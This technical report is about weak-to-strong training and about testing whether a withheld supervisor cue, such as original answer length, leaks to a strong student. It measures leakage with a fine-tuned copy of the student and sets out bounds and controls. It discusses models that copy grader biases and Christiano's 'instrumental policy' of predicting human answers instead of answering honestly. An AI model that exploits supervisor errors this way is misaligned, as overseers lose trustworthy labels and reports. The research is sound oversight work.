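# Fine-tuning a copy of the strong student to test whether withheld supervisor cues leak

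## Why a withheld cue may still reach the student

Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a capable AI model, the *student*, on labels from a less capable person or model, the *supervisor*. Researchers study it because people may have to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, and some of the labels they give will then be wrong. These wrong labels are called *supervisor errors*. The aim is for the student to learn the task the supervisor meant to teach without learning the supervisor's errors.

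Suppose a company hires graders to mark answers to technical questions as good or poor, and the graders favour long answers. Automatic graders can have the same fault. *Graders should cheat* (2025) reported that a Gemini Pro model acting as a grader was biased towards verbosity, though less so when it also had material such as a reference answer. Length is a *cue* in these cases, meaning a feature that the supervisor saw or that swayed it, and that can explain its errors. The source of an answer or the identity of the annotator can also be a cue. A student trained on these labels as they stand may well come to favour long answers too. One remedy is to withhold the cue by shortening every answer to about the same length and never telling the student how long the original was. The *student input* is what the student sees after the cue is withheld.

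Shortening an answer may not remove all trace of its original length. A text cut from 900 words to 100 can be denser, or cover more points, than one that started at 120. Some questions also attract long answers, so the question alone gives a hint about the length. *Leakage* is the degree to which a model can still predict a withheld cue from the student input.

### Why hiding the cue should help

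The student is like someone learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader considers only grammatical readings, and most typos are ungrammatical, so no rule the reader would consider predicts where they fall. The reader therefore accepts some mismatch between the rules and the page, and learns roughly what a clean edition contains. But an attentive reader could also learn errors that follow a pattern, such as the omission of every minus sign in the algebra chapters.

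For errors with no pattern at all, the mathematics is simple. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the standard result for yes-or-no labels. Let each label flip with probability η, and let R be the true error rate of some rule the student might adopt. The rule then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η)R.

While the noise rate η is below one half, the factor (1 − 2η) is positive, and the rule with the fewest true errors also has the fewest disagreements with the labels. With η at 0.2, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong one time in ten disagrees with 26%. At one half, every rule disagrees with half the labels, and they carry no information. Above one half, the worst rule fits best because most of the labels are wrong. Even below one half, the number of labels required by the guarantee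 that Diochnos proves grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so 40% noise requires nine times as many labels as 20%.

When graders like long answers, their errors depend on length, and withholding that cue is meant to make the errors look random to the student. Take 1,000 poor answers that read much alike once shortened. Suppose 300 were originally long and the graders wrongly marked 240 of those as good, along with only 35 of the 700 short ones. If the student cannot tell the two groups apart, it matches the most labels by calling every answer poor, which agrees with 725 labels and is correct in all 1,000 cases. But if it can still recognise the 300 long ones, it can match 905 labels by calling those good, and it is then wrong 300 times. Ordinary training will tend to move the student to this second rule because it fits the labels better. Hiding the length would not have helped if the graders had mislabelled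 600 of the 1,000, since "good" would then have been the best guess for the whole group.

### Christiano's proposal and his objections to it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered a broader version of this idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). A model trained to answer people's questions might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what a human would say, which he called the instrumental policy. If the model knew little about humans and about how its training worked, predicting their answers would be hard, and answering honestly might be easier to learn.

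He did not recommend the approach. Some leakage seemed inevitable to him, because a model can learn something about how people reason from anything they have made, and use it to guess their answers. He wrote that moderate leakage might be fine, though it would make him uncomfortable. He was wary of any safety measure that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable model, and likened it to "security through obscurity", which means protecting a system by concealing how it works. He also worried that a model could work out how humans see the world from the training answers alone, whatever else the designers hide.

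This last worry also applies to the grading example. The student will learn from the labels that graders favour long answers as soon as it can tell which answers were long, so the only thing worth hiding is the length of each answer. The worry about fixed secrets matters most to a company that keeps one shortening procedure for several generations of models, because the procedure stays the same while the reader gets better.

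A comment below Christiano's post discusses designs in which an adversary tries to extract the hidden facts and the model learns to defeat it. The commenter argues that an adversary trained to answer questions about humans may learn the facts for itself, in which case its success is not evidence of a leak. If the designers limit its time or compute to prevent this, it may miss facts that the model has obscured. The first problem does not apply to answer length, which varies from one answer to the next, so a model that predicts it for answers it has never seen must be getting it from the input. The second problem applies to any attempt to measure leakage, because a weak adversary can miss what a strong student would find.

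### What students have done with supervisor errors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the paper that gave the field its name, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small language models on true labels and used them as supervisors for larger models in the GPT-4 family. They also trained the larger models on true labels to get a ceiling. They then measured the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly scores zero, as EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, points out. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, the task closest to the grading example.

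Part of the shortfall came from copied errors. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have agreed with some of its mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Yet larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students, despite having more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

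Burns and colleagues warned against taking comfort from this, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text, and may easily imitate human errors. The warning seems right for a bias like the graders' preference for long answers. That preference is easier to predict than the quirks of a small language model, so the fact that large students overlooked those quirks is weak evidence that they would overlook the preference too.

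Appendix E of the same paper bears more directly on withheld cues, because it holds the error rate fixed and changes only where the errors fall. One experiment used simple linear classifiers on top of a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor had access to some of the features and the student to all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor. When random flips at the same rate replaced the supervisor's errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels. A third version added random flips to one supervisor's labels, and the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, which brought it close to that supervisor's original accuracy.

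Another experiment in the appendix placed the errors on the longest prompts. Students learned these errors much faster than those of a real weak model. When the errors were random flips, students often did not learn them at all, and their accuracy kept improving through training. In the most extreme case, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's label into the prompt, and the gap recovered fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. In all these cases, the student could see whatever predicted the errors. Nobody tested whether the student could infer the prompt length when it was hidden.

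Later work mostly confirms that predictable errors do more damage than unpredictable ones, with exceptions. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) had a medical image model label 50,000 tissue samples for cancer. The model got 27.2% of them wrong, and the researchers added between 10 and 1,000 expert labels. Students trained on the mixture reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.85. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a diseased sample above a healthy one, with 0.5 for guessing.) When the same share of errors was placed at random, students reached 0.94 to 0.96. On chest X-rays with 15 labels, students instead did better with the model's errors (0.62 to 0.63) than with random ones (0.58 to 0.60). Most of the findings there are rare, so flipping 28% of labels at random left the true cases far outnumbered by false ones. Diochnos's guarantee assumes enough labels for the noise to average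 out, and 5,000 noisy ones were evidently too few. The labelling model in this study was larger than its students, so the result concerns the structure of errors and does not show how a stronger student treats a weaker supervisor.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, comes closer to the idea of a cue. The models were language models trained from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. The measure was the share of probability that a model gave the right solution, set against all the wrong ones that could have occurred. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the results depended on how the wrong solution came about:

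| How the training data picked the wrong solution | Share for the right solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 55–57% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49–51% |
| By the last digit of one visible number | 43–45% |
| By the last digits of two or three numbers (418 and 474 million parameters only) | 48–49% |

The choice was harder for the models to learn when it depended on more digits, and the share rose back towards 50%, roughly as expected if a partly hidden cue does partial harm. But even with the one-digit cue, the right solution still had a higher probability than the wrong one the cue selected. Krestnikov could not rule out that the low share reflects lower confidence in the right solution rather than a real shift towards the wrong system. The experiment also had no supervisor and no pretrained student.

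How much of this carries over depends on the student. Goel and colleagues studied twelve pairs of weak and strong models on fifteen language tasks in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). According to Li and Cai's *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), that work showed that the student's gain depends on how supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. In Li and Cai's own theory, linear students inherit the parts of a supervisor's error that they can represent and filter out the rest.

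The number of labels also matters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a linear student and supervisor of equal capacity and finds that the student outperforms the supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels. With too few, the student lacks signal, and with too many, it inherits the supervisor's noise. The paper cites a 2025 study in which Busbridge and colleagues found the same decline in language models as the number of labels grew. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory, the supervisor is a fixed function, so its errors repeat and become easier to learn with more labels. By the same reasoning, a faint leak that does no harm in a small training run could do harm in a larger one.

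To test for leakage, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the student to predict the withheld cue from the student input alone. The developer then scores the copy on examples it has not seen, against a baseline that ignores the input. The developer discards the copy and treats its score as a ceiling on how much of the cue the student could recover, reasoning that training aimed at the cue should recover at least as much of it as training aimed at something else. A search found no study that ran this test on a weak-to-strong student, and the evidence for it comes from similar prediction tasks.

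## In what sense the copy's score is an upper bound

The copy's score is a lower bound on how much information about the cue the student's input contains. If five further assumptions hold, it is also an upper bound on how much of the cue the student will recover. The developer needs the upper bound because a low score is reassuring only if the student could not recover more of the cue than the copy did.

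### Usable information

Accuracy is a poor unit for these bounds. If 95% of the answers started out short, a model that always guesses "short" is right 95% of the time without learning anything from the text. Measuring in bits avoids this problem. The *entropy* of a cue is the uncertainty about it before seeing the input, which is 1 bit for a yes/no cue that splits the examples evenly. The *log loss* of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true value. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 50%, 0.15 bits if it was 90%, and 3.32 bits if it was 10%.

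Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure from these quantities, known as V-information or *usable information*. V stands for a family of models. For a cue C and a student input X, the formula is

I_V(X → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | X).

H_V(C) is the lowest average log loss that any model in the family can reach without the input, and H_V(C | X) is the lowest with it. For the models in this test, H_V(C) is the cue's entropy. The family must include models that ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If the family contained every possible function, the formula would give Shannon's mutual information, which includes all the information the input contains about the cue, however hard it is to extract.

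Suppose the developer labels each answer "long" or "short" according to which side of the median its original length fell. A copy that always gives its guess 90%, and is right 90% of the time, does 0.85 bits better than the baseline on each correct guess and 2.32 bits worse on each wrong one. The average gain is 0.53 bits. Other copies with the same accuracy can score quite differently:

| How the copy predicts | Accuracy | Score (bits) |
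|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence in every guess | 90% | 0.53 |
| Certain about four answers in five, 50–50 on the rest | 90% | 0.80 |
| 60% confidence in every guess | 60% | 0.03 |
| Certain about one answer in five, 50–50 on the rest | 60% | 0.20 |
| 90% confidence in every guess | 60% | −0.42 |

If the copy does slightly better than chance on every answer, the leak is weak. If it can tell the original length of one answer in five with certainty, a student could learn the graders' errors on those answers. The negative score in the last row comes from overconfidence. The guesses are still better than chance, so the developer should correct the confidence levels before concluding that nothing leaks.

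For the leakage test, the family is every model the developer could reach by fine-tuning the student. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, used fine-tuned models in this way to measure how much the text of a product listing on the online marketplace Etsy reveals about whether an AI agent would select the product. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters twice, once with the listing text and once without it, and compared the two log losses on listings that neither model had seen. They did this for listings from before and after ChatGPT's release and found that the later ones carried 0.143 bits more. The leakage test has the same design, with the cue in place of the agent's decision.

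Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, used the measure to look for unwanted patterns in training data, mostly with T5, a smaller language model. One of their datasets asks whether one sentence follows from another. The full text carried 0.969 bits about the answer, and the words shared by the two sentences carried 0.289 bits on their own. They also found that a length difference between two responses was a common artefact in human preference datasets. Estimates can land slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero, so they treated anything under 0.01 bits as no usable information. A copy with 60% accuracy and matching confidence would score about three times that threshold.

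### A lower bound on what the input contains

A copy can fall short of the best possible prediction, and its score then understates what the input contains. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, set out the algebra for *probes*, which are models that learn to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the internal representation of a language model. The same algebra holds for a copy that predicts a cue from the student input:

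copy's score = mutual information − average gap between the copy's probabilities and the true ones.

The gap here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is never negative. Suppose the text justifies 90% confidence in a guess about every answer, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the copy never goes above 75% confidence, its log loss rises from 0.47 to 0.57 bits and its score falls to 0.43, although the missing 0.10 bits are still in the input.

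Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should use the probe that predicts best, however complex it is, because every probe gives a lower bound and the best predictor gives the tightest one. Many researchers had preferred simple probes because a powerful probe might learn the task itself and so reveal little about the representation. Others disagreed with Pimentel and colleagues, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends comparing a probe with a randomised control instead of relying on its log loss alone. The dispute matters when the question is what a particular representation adds. In the leakage test, it is acceptable for the copy to learn the task for itself, because the student may learn it too. The case for using the strongest available model is therefore better here than it was for probes.

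The experiments in the same paper show that a strong model can miss information that is present in its input. Pimentel and colleagues compared representations from BERT, an early language model that takes the whole sentence into account, with a table that gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's representation of a word contains at least as much information about its part of speech as the fixed vector does, because the word itself can be recovered from it. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 probes and kept the best, yet the probe on BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty while the probe on the fixed vectors left 0.23, so the probe on BERT must have missed at least about 0.13 bits. The researchers attributed this to limited training data. Developers can use the same kind of comparison as an easy check on the copy,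 because if any other model beats it on the same inputs, the copy has missed something.

A developer cannot realistically prove from the data that the input contains almost no information about the cue. The closing remarks of *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) explain why. Such a proof would have to show that a lot of uncertainty remains for every possible predictor, including models far more powerful than any that exist. McAllester and Stratos compare this guarantee to a proof that superintelligence does not exist, and they do not expect anyone to find one. Their main theorem concerns the opposite task, guaranteeing that information is high. Without assumptions about the data, no method can use N samples to guarantee more than 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 10,000 samples the limit is about 34 bits, so it does not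 prevent a developer from showing that the input contains information about a yes/no cue, which carries at most one bit.

Suppose 10,000 different texts each have a "long" or "short" label. The labels might be coin flips, or they might follow an arbitrary rule that fixes the label for every possible text but has no pattern a model could learn. Because no text occurs twice, the two datasets look exactly alike, even though the input contains no information about the label in the first case and fully determines it in the second.

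Encryption is the realistic version of that second case. Suppose the shortening tool stamps each answer with its original length, encrypted with random padding, and nobody involved in the training has the key. Unlimited computation could break the encryption and recover the length, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but every practical model scores close to zero. Xu and colleagues used text encrypted with RSA to show why they wanted a measure that depends on the observer. For the developer, a score of zero badly underestimates the information in the input but correctly estimates how much of it the student can use, because the student cannot break the encryption either.

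The example also shows why the family has to be limited to the models that fine-tuning can reach, and not extended to everything the network could compute. Some setting of the student's weights has the key built in, and with enough written reasoning a network with those weights could probably decode every stamp. Training on examples would not find that setting, because finding it would amount to breaking the cipher. The copy and the student are trained differently, so the developer has to argue that the student's training will not reach a better predictor of the cue than the copy.

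### An upper bound on what the student will use

Suppose the student learns some way of telling which answers were originally long while it is learning to grade. The copy starts from the same weights, sees the same inputs, and has the same opportunity to reason about them. It also trains on at least as many examples, each labeled as originally long or short. If this training works, the copy should tell long answers from short ones at least as well as the student does, so its score is an upper bound on how well the student recovers the cue.

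Xu and colleagues prove that adding models to a family never raises the lowest log loss the family can reach. So if every predictor the student might acquire is also available to the copy, the copy's best available predictor is at least as good as any of them. How the developer runs the test determines whether they are all available and whether training finds the best one.

The copy's score is an upper bound only if the copy and the student start from the same weights, which is easy to arrange on the day of the test but harder to keep true. If the developer later trains the student on other tasks, or uses the same shortening procedure for next year's model, the old score no longer applies. A developer may also save money by testing a smaller model, or by training only a small set of added weights in the copy while training all of the student's. Either choice can leave the student with options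 that the copy lacked. Frey and Ethayarajh trained all of their model's weights, and a test meant to give an upper bound should do the same if the student's training will.

For its score to serve as an upper bound, the copy needs the same inputs and time to reason as the student. Differences in inputs are easy to overlook. The student may grade five answers side by side, which lets it compare how dense they are, while the copy sees one at a time. The student may also see file names or the order of the examples when the copy does not. Time to reason matters because computation, although it cannot add to the mutual information between an input and a cue, can add to the usable information, as decrypting a message makes it readable. A student that writes several pages before grading could list the points in a shortened answer and estimate how long a full treatment of each would have been. A copy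 that has to reply "long" or "short" at once cannot work this out in writing first. If the student will reason before it answers, the copy needs as much room to reason, and training in how to use it for this task.

The copy's inputs should also come from the same mix of questions that the student will train on. Frey and Ethayarajh point out that estimates of usable information assume the training and held-out examples follow the same distribution. A score from short factual questions is not an upper bound for a student that will train on legal essays, where shortening may leave much clearer traces.

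For its score to be an upper bound, the copy needs at least as much data about length as the student gets. A developer may have half a million grades for the student but only a few thousand answers with a record of the original length. The copy's labels are more direct, which makes up for some of the difference. In the earlier example of 1,000 poor answers, a label that states whether an answer was originally long carries 0.88 bits about its length on average, while the grader's label carries 0.43 bits. By this crude count, a student with a little more than twice as many labels as the copy receives more information about length than the copy did. The count ignores how easily training can use each kind of label, but it is a reason not to assume that a few thousand cue labels match hundreds of thousands of grades.

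**Treating the copy's score as an upper bound assumes that the cue labels teach the cue at least as well as the supervisor's labels do.** This seems clear when the cue label records exactly what swayed the supervisor, but often it won't. For example, the developer may record the number of words when the graders responded to the number of bullet points. The student can then learn to detect traces of bullet points from the graders' labels, while the copy is trained on word counts. A badly chosen threshold causes a similar problem. If the graders favour only answers of more than 1,500 words, a copy trained to separate answers at a median of 300 words may learn little about the few answers above 1,500.

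The assumption can also fail when two cues act together. Suppose half the graders like long answers, the other half like short ones, and each grader corrects the typos in the answers they like. Tidy spelling then shows that the grader liked the answer, but not whether the answer was long or which kind of grader handled it, because half the answers that graders like are short. Separate copies trained to predict length and the kind of grader could both score zero, and the student could still use the spelling to predict which poor answers received good marks. Testing directly whether the supervisor's errors can be predicted would catch this.

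**Successful optimisation.** Usable information is defined by the best model in the family, but a training run may not find that model. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that there is no guarantee it will for large language models, and Zhang and colleagues say the same of neural networks in general. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of an estimate, but it includes a term that grows with the family's capacity to fit arbitrary labels. A large language model can memorise thousands of arbitrary labels, so the limit is probably too loose to be useful for a copy of the student. The limit also assumes that training has found the model that best fits the training data, and evidence later in this report shows that fine-tuning sometimes falls well short of that.

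The copy's score is a valid ceiling even if its search is imperfect, as long as its training finds the cue at least as well as the student's training does. This should usually hold, because the student's training is aimed at something else. For example, a copy that recovers 80% of the usable information still gives a valid ceiling for a student that would recover 50%. This argument is the best reason to trust the test, but it is weaker when the student trains for much longer than the copy, or when the developer tries many training recipes on the student and only one on the copy.

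Repeated use can also undermine the test. The developer may revise the shortening tool each time the copy detects a leak, and stop when it detects none. This selects for a tool whose traces this particular copy misses, not necessarily one that leaves none. A final test with a different training recipe or more data would give some protection.

A developer can address most of these problems by matching the weights and inputs, collecting more cue labels and training the copy for longer. But choosing the right cue requires understanding why the supervisor makes mistakes, and no amount of training on the wrong cue will reveal that it is wrong. The choice of cue is probably the least secure part of the argument.

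### Cues that vary and facts that do not

The test works only for a cue that varies between examples. Graders' preference for long answers, for instance, is the same for every example, so its entropy across the dataset is zero. Every model therefore scores zero bits on it, whether or not the student could work it out.

Fine-tuning the copy on questions about what graders like would not help, because the copy could learn the answers from the test itself. According to the comment under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* that raised this problem, mutual information avoids it because it concerns a random variable that the adversary never observes directly. Treating "what humans are like" the same way would require repeating the whole training process in many worlds with different kinds of humans.

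Original length varies from answer to answer, so fine-tuning can teach the copy a general pattern, which is what a long answer tends to look like after shortening. The student isn't taught this pattern directly and has to work it out from the supervisor's labels or from what it learned in pretraining. The copy's score is therefore an upper bound on what the student recovers, not a prediction of it.

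The annotator's identity involves both kinds of secret. Which annotator graded an answer varies from one answer to the next, and the test can measure whether the input reveals it. A particular annotator's generosity is fixed, and the student will learn it from the labels once it can tell which ones came from that annotator.

Christiano drew a related distinction from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows its design, as long as the key is secret. He was more hopeful about making the training process too complex to predict by having other AI systems take part in it, which he compared to hiding a key or giving the defender a computational advantage. Assigning each answer to a grader at random is a simple way to create a key. A student that has learned every grader's habits still cannot tell which habits apply to a given answer, unless formatting or file order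 reveals something about the assignment. The copy can test for such leaks. Random assignment does not protect against a habit that all the graders share, because the student can predict that habit's effect without knowing who marked the answer.

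## Setting up the test

Most of the effort in the test goes into the data and the controls. A copy can score well because a question was also in its training data, or badly because a training run failed, and neither result is evidence about leakage.

### From the log to the score

The developer logs the cue before the shortening tool runs, because the original length is hard to reconstruct afterwards. The log should hold exact values, such as 912 words, so the developer can change the cut-off between "long" and "short" later. It should describe the version the graders saw and include related features, such as the number of bullet points, in case the graders were responding to those.

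The developer then pairs each logged value with the exact text that enters the student model, because text saved earlier in the pipeline may lack a file name or an instruction that the student will see. This input has to exclude the grade, since the student must produce the grade itself. Graders favour long answers, so a copy that saw the grade could guess the answer's length from it.

The copy starts from the checkpoint (saved weights) at which the student's training on the graders' labels will begin. Running the test on the student itself would teach it the cue the developer wants to hide, and would probably damage the student's writing. *CLSGen* (2026) reports that a language model fine-tuned only to classify starts losing some of its ability to generate text as soon as training begins.

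The developer can give the copy a classification head, a small new layer that outputs one number per category, or train it to name the category in words. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, compared the two approaches on patent documents and found no significant difference between the best model of each kind. However, both approaches could fail badly. One small model with a head sorted news articles into four topics with 24% accuracy, no better than guessing, and reached 92% when the researchers gave it more trainable weights. When models named the categories, changing the answer format raised one score from 0.26 to 0.84, largely because many answers did not fit the format the scoring program expected. The developer can avoid that problem by reading the probabilities the model gives to the category names, as *VRLLM* (2026) does, instead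 of generating text and parsing it. Naming the category is closer to the student's own training if the student will write its grades as words. It is still worth trying both approaches and keeping whichever has the lower log loss on validation data, which is set aside for such choices.

The developer should train the copy at least as thoroughly as they will train the student, and repeat the training from several random starting points. A failed run and a null result look the same in the final score, but the training loss usually distinguishes them. If the copy can't fit its training labels, the run failed. If it fits them but does no better than the baseline on new examples, it has memorised the labels without finding a pattern.

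The score is how much lower the copy's log loss is than the baseline's on held-out examples. With a few fixed categories, the baseline can use each category's frequency in the training data, which gives almost the same number as fine-tuning a second model. Before scoring, the developer uses the validation data to correct the copy's confidence, since even the best patent classifier with a classification head had confidence that was off by about nine percentage points on average. The developer should report accuracy alongside the score because it is easier to interpret. To calculate the margin of error, the developer should resample whole questions, because four answers to the same question are not independent.

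### Length

For length, the copy predicts which of several bins the original word count fell into. Four bins with equal numbers of answers give a baseline of 2 bits and 25% accuracy. If the developer suspects that graders respond to a threshold, such as 1,500 words, one of the bins should start there.

A shortened answer can reveal its original length in several ways, and the developer can check most of them by giving a copy only part of the input. The question is one. *Length Value Model* (2026) predicted the length of a language model's answers to mathematics problems with an average error of 27% from the question alone, and 15% when it could also read part of the answer. A copy that sees only the question measures this part of the leak. The rest is what the answer adds:

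I_V(X → C | Q) = H_V(C | Q) − H_V(C | Q, X),

where Q is the question, X the shortened answer and C the cue. Zhang and colleagues use this conditional form to ask what a text adds beyond a known feature.

The length of the shortened text can also be a clue. If the target is 100 words but long originals tend to come out at 110 and short ones at 90, the student could tell them apart by length. It probably will, since *LARFT* (2026) found that the early layers of a language model already encode the length of the text so far. A classifier given only the final word count is enough to check for this.

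Cutting every answer off at 100 words equalizes the word counts but still leaves a clue to each answer's original length, because long answers open differently from short ones. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained simple probes on the internal states of language models to predict how many tokens (words or pieces of words) remained at each point in an answer. The probes beat the best constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On school mathematics problems, the probe for one model was off by about 35 tokens on average, compared with 70 for the constant guess. The models were reading answers they had written themselves, so a student that reads someone else's text may do worse.

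Summarising avoids the abrupt cut but tends to make long originals denser. To remove length differences between paired responses, Zhang and colleagues padded the shorter one by repeating it until the two matched. That works for auditing a dataset, but it would not hide the difference from a student, because the repetition makes it obvious which response was short.

### Source

The copy should predict whatever source information the graders could see and react to. If they trusted answers with an "expert" badge, it should predict the badge rather than the website the answer came from.

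The main difficulty is that sources often cover different subjects. If one chatbot wrote most of the medical answers in the data, a copy can name that chatbot by recognising that the subject is medicine. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, avoided this by giving every chatbot the same prompts before they trained a classifier to tell the chatbots apart. The classifier also worked on answers to prompts from other collections. A developer who cannot collect new answers can instead hold out whole prompts and topics from training and test the copy on those.

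Topic labels are not always enough for this, because topics with different labels can share much of their vocabulary. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, give the example of "restaurants" in the training data and "cooking" in the test data. They represent each topic by the average embedding of its texts (a list of numbers that captures roughly what a text is about) and build up a set of dissimilar topics one at a time. At each step, they multiply each remaining topic's average similarity to the topics already chosen by its highest similarity to any of them, and add the topic with the lowest product. They also built a deliberately naive model that is given only content words, with the most common words masked. If such a model identifies the source as accurately as the copy does, the copy may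 be relying on subject matter.

The developer should report one score for ordinary held-out questions and another for held-out topics. The score on held-out topics measures whether the writing itself reveals its source. But the student will also see the topic, and if medical answers mostly come from one chatbot, it can use the topic to guess the source. The ceiling should therefore be the higher of the two scores.

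### Annotators who write and annotators who label

Some annotators write part of what the student reads, such as a question, a model answer or an explanation, and leave traces of their style in the text. Others only assign a label, such as "good" or "poor". They add nothing to the student's input, so the only possible clue to their identity is which answers they were given to grade.

When the withheld cue is the writer's identity, the copy predicts who wrote the text. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) fine-tuned BERT to do this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using three datasets in which crowdworkers had written the questions or sentences. The held-out examples must come from the same people as the training examples, because a model cannot identify a writer who is absent from its training data. Geva and colleagues also recommended test sets with entirely new annotators, but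 those were meant to check whether a model had learned the task or only the habits of a few workers.

If several people wrote about the same item, all their texts should go on the same side of the split. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, split four annotators' explanations of their labels this way. Their classifier identified the right annotator 57% of the time from a single explanation and 96% of the time from the average of 50. A student that sees several texts by one person together could recognise that person far more easily, so the copy should see texts grouped the same way.

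When people only label answers, the copy predicts who marked each one. Companies often hand out work in batches, and *Who and What?* (2026) reconstructed the batches in one dataset by looking for items that shared the same annotators. If a batch covers one subject or one week, the student may be able to recognise the batch and learn how generous its grader was. Randomly assigning each answer separately solves this, but randomly assigning whole batches doesn't, because every answer in a batch still goes to the same person.

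If each answer is assigned to a grader at random, the copy should score zero at predicting the grader's identity. This makes the grader's identity a good *negative control*, a target on which any success points to a fault in the test. According to *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guide for medical researchers, a control should have no causal link to the variable of interest and should be open to the same biases. The grader's identity meets both conditions if the developer uses the same splits, training and scoring as for length. Success could mean, for example, that file names contain the grader's initials.

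A score of zero on this control is weaker evidence. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls, warns that two opposite biases can cancel out and that a control may not share the bias that matters. If the file name still contained the original word count, the length test would be worthless, but the grader test would still come out at zero. The grader test would also come out at zero if the copy were broken.

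### Splitting the data

A random split is usually wrong because related examples end up in both the training and test sets. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, measured this on two sets of government purchase records, in which a model must assign each item a product code. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, and after a random split about 61% of the test items in each set also appeared in the training data. On one set, the best simple classifier correctly labelled about 56% of the repeated items and 32% of the new ones. When Gupta's company used its own system on new items, human reviewers accepted 32% of its suggestions, so the lower figure was the realistic one. On the other set, the random split also hid a fine-tuned network's advantage over a method that looks up the most similar text. In a leakage test, the same effect could make a small classifier look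 as good as the fine-tuned copy.

In the grading example, all answers to a question should stay on the same side of the split, along with any rewritten versions. Searching for near-identical text will not find every rewrite. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) reports that a search for shared word sequences found close copies of social media posts but missed paraphrases. The researchers therefore tracked which post each version came from and kept all versions of a post on the same side. The developer should keep the same kind of record and make the split before cutting long texts into pieces.

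Batches and dates need similar care. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a collection of time-series datasets, points out that a model can pass a test by recognising the person, device or recording session behind an example. In grading, a model could similarly recognise a batch whose answers share an unusual layout. Dates matter if something changed while the company was collecting data. Suppose the shortening tool was updated in March, and answers also became longer that month. The copy could then tell long answers from short ones by recognising the tool's version. The student could too if its training data covered both periods, but the clue would disappear in data from April onwards. Training on earlier months and testing on later ones shows how much of the score depends on such clues.

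A serious leak in a rare category may barely change the average score. If 2% of answers were originally longer than 1,500 words, the cue "over 1,500 words" has an entropy of only 0.14 bits. A copy that identifies half of those answers with certainty, but cannot tell the other half from shorter answers, scores 0.06 bits and raises accuracy from 98% to 99%. The developer should therefore report how many answers in each category the copy identifies, as well as the overall score. To handle annotators who wrote very few texts, Geva and colleagues gave the five most productive annotators their own categories and grouped everyone else as "other".

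### Shuffled labels

In the simplest control, the developer shuffles the cue among the training examples, trains a new copy and scores it on the true cue. The copy should do no better than chance. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists reusing published models, treats a clearly higher score as a sign of leaked data or an error in the procedure. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) reports the expected result with shuffled labels, in which the training loss kept falling while the test loss got worse.

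This control does not detect duplicates, because a memorised text has a random label in training and its true one in the test. To detect them, the developer gives each question one random label and uses it for every answer to that question, in both the training and test data. If the split has kept the questions apart, the labels in the test data are unpredictable, so a copy that beats chance must be recognising questions it has seen. The idea comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). In that paper, every word in a vocabulary got a random label. Most words in the test data also appeared in the training data, and a small neural network got 92.8% of the random labels right, compared with 97.3% for real parts of speech. A developer can apply the same check to batches or writers.

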